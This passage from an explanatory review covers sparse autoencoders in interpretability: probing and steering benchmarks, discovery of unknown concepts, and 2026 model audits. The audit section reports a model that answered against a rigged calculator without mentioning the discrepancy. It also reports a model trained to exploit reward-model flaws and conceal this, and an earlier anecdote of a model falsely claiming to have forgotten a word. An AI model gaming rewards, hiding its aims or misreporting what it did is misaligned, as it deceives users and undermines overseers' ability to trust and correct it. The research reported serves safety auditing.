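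Kantamneni and colleagues expected the units to help most when data were poor, because choosing among a few meaningful concepts should be easier than learning a new direction. They reduced the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 per cent and, in a separate test, mislabelled up to half of the examples. The autoencoder probes brought no meaningful improvement on average in any of these conditions. When the researchers changed the kind of text after training, for example by translating it or by replacing historical figures with cartoon characters, the probes often did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations.

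Some of the probes' failures on the changed texts came from irrelevant units that had matched the training data by chance. For example, a probe for the phrase "living room" in English sentences used eight units, including one for mentions of living rooms and one for objects in scientific experiments. Keeping only the unit that another language model ranked as most relevant improved performance on the changed texts in two of the three tasks examined, by 0.024 and 0.052 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

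The units might not help because the encoder computes them from the activation vector, so they can't contain any information about the text that the vector lacks, and the sparse code discards some of what the vector has. They could help only by presenting the information in a more convenient form. The negative result suggests that the form was not convenient enough to make up for the loss. The result is weak evidence about whether the model uses the directions, since a probe can succeed with information the model doesn't use and fail with a direction the model relies on.

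The autoencoders looked more promising for finding mislabelled data and false correlations, but Kantamneni and colleagues could get similar results with simple methods. They did not rule out other uses, and they cite an earlier study by Karvonen and others in which removing units worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) when labelled data were scarce.

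### Steering against a prompt

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison for steering. They used two layers in each of two sizes of Gemma 2, with the public Gemma Scope dictionaries, which are JumpReLU autoencoders. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the automatic descriptions of the dictionary's units, so every concept should have had a corresponding unit.

The competing methods got 144 examples per concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote half of these to include the concept, and the other half were ordinary responses without it. One method, difference-in-means, uses the same subtraction that Templeton and colleagues had tried with a few examples. Others fine-tuned the model, and the simplest asked for the concept in the prompt.

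A language model gave each steered response three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, whether it was related to the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which a low rating pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any rating of 0 gives 0. A model that turns every answer towards the Golden Gate Bridge could therefore get 2 for the concept and still score 0 overall. The researchers chose each method's steering strength using half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

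Prompting steered the models best, followed by fine-tuning. The autoencoders were not competitive and did worse than difference-in-means. They also did worse at detecting concepts, where difference-in-means was among the best methods. Difference-in-means had mostly failed for Templeton and colleagues, but here, with 144 examples, it worked better than an autoencoder unit. The number of examples is a likely reason for the change, though the models and autoencoders were also different.

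Wu and colleagues' examples were also cheap, at less than $0.00006 each, or less than a cent for 144. Templeton and colleagues had argued that a dictionary only has to be trained once, while a probe or steering vector needs a new dataset for every concept. But a dictionary saves very little when a language model can easily write about the concept.

A direction can score poorly at steering even if the model uses it. The automatic description may be wrong, or splitting and absorption may have spread the concept over several units, so that changing one unit changes only part of the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give some support to the first explanation. When they selected and labelled units with a supervised method, the autoencoders closed much of the gap in steering performance with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights.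 The supervised step does give up some of the convenience of a method that was supposed to need no labels. They also found that very sparse codes may not be necessary for good steering.

These benchmarks did not include L1 autoencoders like those of Bricken et al., Cunningham et al. and Templeton et al. L1 autoencoders would probably not have done better, since JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately at the same sparsity.

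The results led Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team to announce in 2025 that it would give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Nanda, a co-author of the probing study, belongs to that team. The team did not abandon sparse autoencoders, and it released its Gemma Scope 2 collection later that year.

### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, reply that the benchmarks tested the wrong kind of task, because in both probing and steering the researcher names the concept in advance. Many good tools exist for such tasks, but most of them cannot produce a list of concepts that nobody has named. An autoencoder produces such a list as it trains. Three of the paper's five authors also proposed the atomic theory of features.

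They give two main examples of success. In the first, researchers look for properties of a headline that predict how many people will click on it, or properties of a speech in Congress that predict the speaker's party. The units supply thousands of candidates, such as protest, economic inequality or criticism of inaction by Congress. A familiar concept such as surprise can still be "unknown" in this sense, because a researcher may not know beforehand that it predicts clicks.

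Whether the model uses the directions matters only in the second example, where researchers ask what a language model represents while it writes a poem or adds two numbers. In the headline example, a direction that only summarises the text would work just as well, because the researcher wants to learn about headlines and can check the concept against the click data.

Templeton and colleagues told Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, and it replied that it had, though a transformer cannot forget text it has already read. They noticed a unit for internal conflict among those active just before the reply. When they fixed this unit at twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. They say they might not have thought to look for internal conflict, in which case they would have had no reason to train a probe for it.

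Another example comes from a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first assumed that it represented each square as black or white, and found no linear features for this. Nanda and others later found linear features for whether a piece belonged to the current player or the opponent. Someone who tests only for concepts chosen in advance can therefore miss a feature by choosing the wrong concept. Sparse autoencoders don't need concepts chosen in advance, but they can miss features too. Templeton and colleagues cite a study by Robert Aizi in which sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board-state features in an Othello network.

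The argument explains the pattern of results well, but failure is harder to detect when autoencoders are judged by the concepts they discover. A list of interesting concepts can't be checked against a correct answer the way a probe can, and nobody can count the important concepts it lacks. Claims of discovery therefore depend on a second test, such as new click data or an intervention in the model. Peng, Movva and colleagues do not say that autoencoders are useless for known concepts, and they cite newer studies in which autoencoders handle those concepts better.

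### Audits in 2026

Companies now use interpretability tools to examine models before releasing them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes several cases from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculator they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy.

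To find out how this happened, they estimated how much individual sparse autoencoder units affected the answer. A unit for "ends in 91" was already active while the model read the problem, and it influenced the answer more than a unit for "ends in 92" at the tool's result. The model had apparently worked out the sum in advance and given its own answer more weight than the tool's. This is better evidence of use than steering at ten times the maximum, because the units were at their natural strengths in a large commercial model. However, it is a single case and the effects are estimates.

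The first clue had come from a newer method, the natural language autoencoder, which also compresses an activation vector and rebuilds it, but uses a piece of text as its code. One copy of the language model receives the vector and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. A second copy tries to reproduce the vector from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. After training, the reconstructions explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance.

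The descriptions are easier to read than a list of units. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that the outputs of the older tools "don't speak for themselves". But the descriptions often get details wrong. For a passage about Korean history, one description named a historical source that the passage did not mention. The training does not directly reward accuracy, so the researchers trust broad themes more than specific claims, especially when a theme recurs over several tokens, and check important findings with other methods. Sparse autoencoders are one such check, because their units are simple functions of the activations and so have less capacity to add information that is not there.

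Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared the two methods in a test audit. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Reward models are the systems that score a model's answers during training. The target had learned about the flaws from invented documents, one of which claimed that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate. An AI agent had to discover that the target knew about these flaws and was exploiting them.

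Agents with a natural language autoencoder could discover this without seeing any of the target's training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had a unit for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that reward models have such biases. In an earlier study of the same target, agents had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder whose training data included the invented documents. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the natural language autoencoder started as a copy of the target and inherited its knowledge of the documents, while the sparse autoencoder had to learn its dictionary from general text. It still exposes a weakness in the case for using sparse autoencoders for discovery. A dictionary is unlikely to contain a concept that rarely occurs in its training text, and the hidden aims an auditor is looking for may be such concepts.

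In June 2026, Anthropic called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool and published early results on a "turn-averaged" version. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says it is still unclear whether current mechanistic methods are enough to catch failures, such as deception, that tests of behaviour miss. One reason to keep using sparse autoencoders is that they need less computation than the newer natural language autoencoders. A natural language autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens for every activation vector, so it is impractical to apply to every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. A sparse autoencoder needs only a matrix multiplication and a ReLU to compute its code, so it could monitor far more text.
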